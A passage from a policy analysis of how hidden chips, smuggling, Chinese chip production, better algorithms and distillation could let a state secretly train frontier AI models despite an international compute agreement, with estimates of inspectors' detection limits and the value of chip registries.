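9 ÷ (1.4 × 2) ≈ 3.2

for the reduction in operations. That is close to Tadepalli's central estimate of 2.5. A 900-fold fall would leave a factor of about 320, which is far above any estimate of general efficiency gains. It is more plausible for a narrow task on which a small model has just caught up with a very large one.

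It is hard to tell how much of the R1 model's low price came from efficiency. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged about 4% of what OpenAI charged for o1, a model of similar ability, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. Some of that difference came from a more efficient model and some probably from OpenAI's markup. A low price per token also may not mean a low cost per task, since some models write much longer answers. When CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks, V4's cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

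For an agreement that limits how much AI a country may run, only the fall in *F* makes a hidden cluster more useful. A lower markup doesn't change what the hardware can do, and faster chips already count as more H100-equivalents. If *F* falls threefold a year, a cluster that can run 100 copies of a model today could run 2,700 copies of an equally capable model in three years. This matters for dangers that depend on the number of copies, such as automated hacking or AI research.

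Running a model also takes much less hardware than training it. DeepSeek V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 GB when stored at 4 bits each, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total. A cluster of that size could therefore run one of the best Chinese models, and it would not have to be declared even under the strictest treaty.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones depend on the test. Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Open-weight models from any country have been four months behind closed ones since January 2026. CAISI, whose evaluation included tests that developers could not have trained on, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

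The most recent estimate of the lag is shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer.

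Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models trail the strongest ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice what the public ones show. Part of the difference could arise because outside companies that host open models for private tests sometimes run them badly. On cyber tasks, Barry puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

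In a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks and failed at the hardest levels. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason, since a distilled model learns best what its developer asked the stronger model to demonstrate. This explanation is plausible but unproven. CAISI also warns that K3's score is based on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

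### A short lag with much less compute

Many people take a short lag as evidence that export controls have failed to keep Chinese developers short of compute. Epoch AI's data allow a rough test of that claim, because they include training compute for a few models with similar capability scores.

| American model (score) | Training compute (FLOP) | Chinese model (score) | Training compute (FLOP) | Months later | Compute ratio |
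|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) | 3.3 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142.2) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | 6.6 × 10^25 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6 | 11 |
| Grok 4 (147.4) | 5.0 × 10^26 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 7 | 86 |

If better algorithms reduce the compute needed 2.5-fold a year, they would reduce it by a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.6 in six. That leaves most of each gap in compute unexplained. The Chinese developers were only several months behind despite using far less compute, so a short lag does not show that they had nearly as many chips.

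Copying is one of several possible explanations for the rest. Epoch AI marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, and xAI may have used compute wastefully. Chinese developers may also have better methods than average, or may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventh of the compute, so small training runs are not unique to Chinese companies. SCSP cautions that benchmark data cannot separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

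### Can a follower overtake its teacher?

The main argument against worrying about distillation is that a copier cannot get ahead of the model it copies. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has been American. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distillers sell models similar to American ones for less but do not match their full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

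Copying should therefore slow down if the leaders stop releasing better models, whether to keep an advantage or because an agreement requires it. The followers would catch up with the last public model within months, but would then have to pay for further progress themselves, and their shortage of chips would matter more than it does now. An agreement that halted frontier training would therefore also remove much of the followers' ability to catch up cheaply.

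This is a good argument about the frontier, with one important exception. A student model that can sometimes solve a problem can keep improving through reinforcement learning, as long as a computer can check its answers. In mathematics or programming, it could in principle surpass its teacher. The reinforcement learning would require additional compute, but distillation would already have brought the student past the stage where it almost never succeeds.

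The argument is much weaker for capabilities that already exist. A halt would not remove weights that people have downloaded, or the millions of model answers that developers have already collected. If some further training could give today's open-weight models a dangerous capability, halting frontier development would come too late to contain it. Negotiators would need to restrict the release of weights before a model with that capability came out, and judge in advance what others could train it to do.

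## When unmonitored compute becomes enough to break an agreement

Hidden chips, better algorithms and copied models all make an agreement easier to break, and their effects multiply. A developer with about 32,500 H100s could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought twenty times that much computing power into China. Whether anyone could use it secretly depends largely on how small a data centre inspectors can find. If algorithms improve at a typically estimated rate, then in a little over a year a developer could train an equally capable model in a data centre small enough that inspectors might miss it.

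### The calculation

A secret training run is possible when

*N* × *s* × *u* × *t* ≥ *C*

*N* is the number of unmonitored chips, *s* is each chip's peak speed, *u* is the share of that speed it achieves, *t* is the length of the run in seconds, and *C* is the compute that the forbidden capability requires. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, it delivers

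(9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP

A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 32,500 H100s, and a run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit in the loosest proposals, takes about 325,000. (The earlier figure of 120,000 H100s for 10^27 FLOP assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic, higher utilisation and ten more days.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 FLOP, so a run of that size is roughly what a leading developer could manage at the start of the year.

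A ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP sets a fixed limit, but better algorithms could lower *C* enough for a developer to build the same dangerous model while staying under it. *C* also depends on who does the training. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need for a given capability. If the requirement halves every 8.4 months, a factor of 61 equals about four years of progress. A secret project that lacked the best methods could be years behind the dates calculated below, while one that started from published weights could be well ahead of them.

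### Why Huawei's share of output is misleading

The table divides the estimated stocks by the number of H100s that each run needs.

| Source of chips | H100e | Runs of 10^26 FLOP at once | Runs of 10^27 FLOP at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled by the end of 2025, central estimate | 660,000 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Smuggled by the end of 2025, low estimate | 290,000 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 | 27 | 2.7 |
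| Huawei's 2026 output, at half of Nvidia's training efficiency | 880,000 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Huawei's 2026 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 121,000 | 4 | 0.4 |

These figures overstate what a secret project could do, because many companies own the chips and use them for other work. But the project would need only a small part of the total.

Huawei's output this year is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects the share to be around 1% in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese memory. That 1% would be about a million H100e, enough for 31 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability also halved every 8.4 months until then, the same chips could train more than 220 models as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Huawei's share falls because Nvidia grows, which does not make Huawei's chips less useful for breaking an agreement. The share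 is a better guide to which country will have the strongest models.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that governments could keep track of most chips and still miss enough for a large training run. China will have roughly 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2026, and a 10^26 FLOP training run would need 32,500, or about 1% of them. A declaration that covered 99% of China's chips would therefore leave out enough for that run. Leaving out one chip in 10,000 would be enough to reach the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP.

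### How small a data centre can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities above about 10,000 H100e if the owners were not hiding them. Inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

The lower figure comes mainly from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The limit is therefore 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. Data centres of that size can be recognised because they need cooling equipment that would look out of place on an ordinary building with the same floor area. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

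Inspectors can also look for high electricity use, but many sites share this trait. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock.

The upper figure is even less certain. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. But investigators who know who owns a chip may not know where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

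Both figures depend on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. But four missed data centres are very few to base a limit on, and nobody had tried to hide the ones the program found. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not study concealment in depth.

The limit will also change as chips improve, because it depends on power and heat. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips perform 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year. If 10 megawatts supports 10,000 H100e today, it would support about 41,000 in three years. The 10^26 run would fit under a 10-megawatt limit in about two and a half years, even without algorithmic progress. Only a developer that could still get new chips would benefit, so an agreement that tracked all new production would largely prevent this.

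### When the run would fit within 10,000 H100e

If algorithms reduce the compute requirement by a factor of *g* each year, the time until *N* H100s become 10,000 is

*T* = ln(*N* ÷ 10,000) ÷ ln *g*

The 8.4-month halving time and its 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months come from the study of published language models that Tadepalli includes in a combined estimate.

| Algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Years for 10^26 FLOP | Years for 10^27 FLOP |
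|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-independent gains only | 1.09 | 13.6 | 40 |
| Halving every 14.3 months | 1.8 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Halving every 8.4 months | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Fivefold a year | 5 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Halving every 4.5 months | 6.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Sixtyfold a year | 60 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Most recent sources support a rate in the middle of the table. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold. Tadepalli estimates 3.2-fold from the falling price of running models, after allowing for better hardware. Barnett's range runs from threefold to the 60-fold estimate for developers catching up with existing models. The first row, which counts only the scale-independent gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, is too optimistic to use for planning.

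The other assumptions matter about as much as the rate of progress. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the 8.4-month halving.

| Change to the 10^26 example | H100s needed today | Years until the run falls below the detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,500 | 1.2 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 65,000 | 1.9 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 16,300 | 0.5 |
| A run of one year instead of 90 days | 8,000 | already below |
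| A tenfold saving from learning from a stronger model | 3,250 | already below |
| A detection limit of 1,000 H100e | 32,500 | 3.5 |
| A detection limit of 100,000 H100e | 32,500 | already below |

A developer willing to train for longer could already complete the run on fewer than 10,000 H100s, although inspectors would have more time to find it. The 1.2-year estimate is therefore best read as the middle of a range from now to perhaps three or four years away.

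### Dividing the run among several sites

A developer may not need to wait if it can train one model at several sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s split across 20 data centres of 5,000 each. They suppose it might cost 30% more than a run at a single site, which a government could easily afford. If the 10^26 run needed 30% more chips, it would take about 42,000 H100s, or nine sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, below the 10-megawatt limit.

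The extra cost is a guess, and nobody has publicly trained a leading model this way over ordinary internet connections. The closest public example is *Covenant-72B* (2026), which its developers call the largest collaborative decentralised pre-training run so far. Each participant used eight Nvidia B200s, equal to roughly 20 H100s. Participants trained separately much of the time and occasionally exchanged updates compressed more than 146-fold. The model has 72 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Llama 3.1-405B.

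*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a much harder case, in which a developer has to train a model like Llama 3.1-405B while the authorities search for it, using sites with no more than 16 H100e each and slow home internet connections. Training Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. On the assumptions used here, that would take at least 770 such sites for 90 days, and the slow connections would raise the number further. Barnett suggests that limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to prevent such runs. If not, inspectors would have to monitor even smaller clusters.

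More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding each of nine sites, and each search was independent, their chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.8^9 ≈ 87%

Dividing a run therefore helps a developer only if each site is considerably harder to find than one large site would be.

Baker and colleagues conclude that dividing a training run weakens inspections that search for undeclared clusters, but need not weaken whistleblower programmes or checks on where each chip has gone. Large projects involve many people who could report a violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 to Llama 3 and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be over 99% with 529 people and 39% with 50. The real chances would probably be lower,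 because a government would choose loyal staff and could threaten all of them. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people a project needs, though some would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

### Will chip production stay concentrated?

Koopmanschap and Barten's plan for tracking every new AI chip relies on production staying concentrated, which it probably will as a share of world output. But if the threshold is a fixed amount of compute, the supply chain that Huawei, SMIC and CXMT are building is already large enough to matter. Epoch AI's forecast of 121,000 H100e with Chinese high-bandwidth memory may be too high for this year, but even half that number would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run at Nvidia's training efficiency, and roughly enough at half that efficiency. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort, halting production at any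 factory that inspectors cannot track, would therefore require China's cooperation as well as Taiwan's and South Korea's.

Their argument about the factories themselves is stronger. They think nobody could currently build an advanced chip factory in secret because it is so large and complex. Barnett likewise considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. If China declared its factories, inspectors would have a limited number of places to visit.

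Inspectors would have to count very accurately, however. At the yield assumed earlier for the Ascend 950, 32,500 H100e would take about 2,100 wafers, or 0.3% of what SMIC could process in a year at the higher estimate of its capacity. Huawei needs about 24,000 wafers a year, each with 176 dies, for its planned 950PR production. An error of three percentage points in the yield would change the number of working dies by about 127,000, enough for 32,000 H100e. So inspectors could not work out the number of chips from wafer deliveries. They would need to count the working dies when the factory tests them, then follow those dies into finished packages.

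Customs records helped reveal the scale of smuggling through Malaysia, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that such records become less effective when a country makes the main components itself.

### How soon each development matters

The table applies the 10^26 example to each way of weakening control.

| Development | When it could provide enough compute |
|---|---|
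| Smuggling | Already. At the 2025 rate, another 32,500 H100e arrive every 25 days. |
| Chinese production | Already. Huawei makes this much in about two weeks, or four weeks if its chips train half as efficiently as Nvidia's. |
| Renting without a licence | Already, but only from about 43 unconnected suppliers. One cluster just below the US licensing threshold would be enough in 3.8 years. |
| Better algorithms | In 1.2 years for a single site of 10,000 H100e. |
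| Learning from stronger models | Already, if it reduces the compute requirement tenfold. |
| Training at several sites | Possibly already, with about nine sites of 5,000 H100s. |

Chinese production matters here only if China does not declare its chips or later leaves the agreement. The dates for rented chips and algorithms assume that the 8.4-month halving continues.

### What better records of chips would buy

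A smaller hidden stock delays the date when it becomes sufficient. If inspectors reduce the stock by a factor of *k*, they gain

ln *k* ÷ ln *g* years

If the compute needed to match a given training run halves every 8.4 months, each tenfold cut in unmonitored chips adds 2.3 years before the remaining chips are enough for that run. If efficiency improves fivefold a year, it adds 1.4 years. Investigators would have to find 98.5% of 660,000 smuggled H100e to leave only 10,000. At the 8.4-month rate, those 10,000 would be too few for the 10^26 run for 1.2 years, and for the 10^27 run for 3.5 years.

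Waiting for the hidden chips to break would not help much. Even if a fifth of them failed each year, the rest could still train more capable models over time, because better algorithms would make the shrinking stock about 2.2 times as useful each year.

**Declared factories.** Inspecting factories would stop the hidden stock from growing, which matters a lot because Huawei alone makes enough chips for 27 runs a year. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories worldwide are needed for AI chips. The main difficulty is that China would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most sensitive factories, and would probably demand similar access to factories that supply Nvidia.

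**Chip registries.** *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a possible registry in which governments would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip, as well as the machines that make the chips. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage or disposal sites, or briefly in transit between them.

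Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If 1% of the chips in a register were missing, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

For China, a 1% diversion would provide roughly enough compute for the 10^26 FLOP run. Catching a diversion large enough for only 10^24 FLOP would take around 30,000 checks. But sampling can reveal only that registered chips are missing, so it can't detect chips that were never registered.

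Counting existing chips is therefore the most urgent of these measures, and governments could start without an agreement. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking resales of high-end chips, requiring large computing companies to report their locations, and offering universities and small firms tax incentives to keep their chips in large data centres. These steps would cost far less than searching for the same chips years later. Barnett thinks the wide spread of AI hardware might be practically impossible to reverse.

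Early counts would still miss most smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues propose dedicated monitoring of the black market, along with interviews and whistleblower programmes. Informants could include hardware sellers and the technicians who install cooling systems. The information would be most useful for checking whether a government was buying chips through smugglers for a secret project.

Work on the technical tools also needs to start early. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding secure monitoring devices to existing chips would take one to three years, and that replacing enough chips with more secure ones would take two to five years. If governments began this work only after signing an agreement, 10,000 H100e could become enough for the 10^26 run before most of the devices were ready.

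### What limits on research would buy

Better records cannot stop algorithms from improving, so Barnett argues that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to hold back development for more than a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives an informal guess that making such research illegal would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. Cutting effort to 10% would extend the 1.2 years to 12 if progress slowed in proportion, but only to 2.4 if progress halved.

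An agreement might well slow algorithmic progress by less than it reduces research effort. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, and the strictest draft treaty would let someone keep 16 undeclared. Inspectors have no reliable way to find every cluster that small. They would have a better chance of finding later-stage research, because many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, and researchers need many more chips to find out which still work.

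The same paper lists 28 ways to check compliance. Some are familiar, such as rewards for whistleblowers and full-time inspectors like those at American nuclear power plants. Others are much more intrusive, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, review of papers before publication, and sting operations. These measures could affect tens of thousands of people, many of them doing lawful work. Reviewers would also see valuable company secrets unless software could check the code without revealing it.

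Restrictions on human researchers would become less effective as AI systems took over more of the research. According to the paper, AI will probably do a substantial share of this work, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. AI systems can be copied and are harder to find than researchers, although monitoring them raises fewer legal objections. Governments would then need to control the models that can do AI research, as well as the chips used to train new ones. Barnett notes that one government would find it very hard to prove to another that it had deleted every copy of such a model.

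Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to enforce a fixed compute limit indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If that took longer than expected, governments could slow chip production and perhaps restrict expensive algorithm experiments. They call this option costly.
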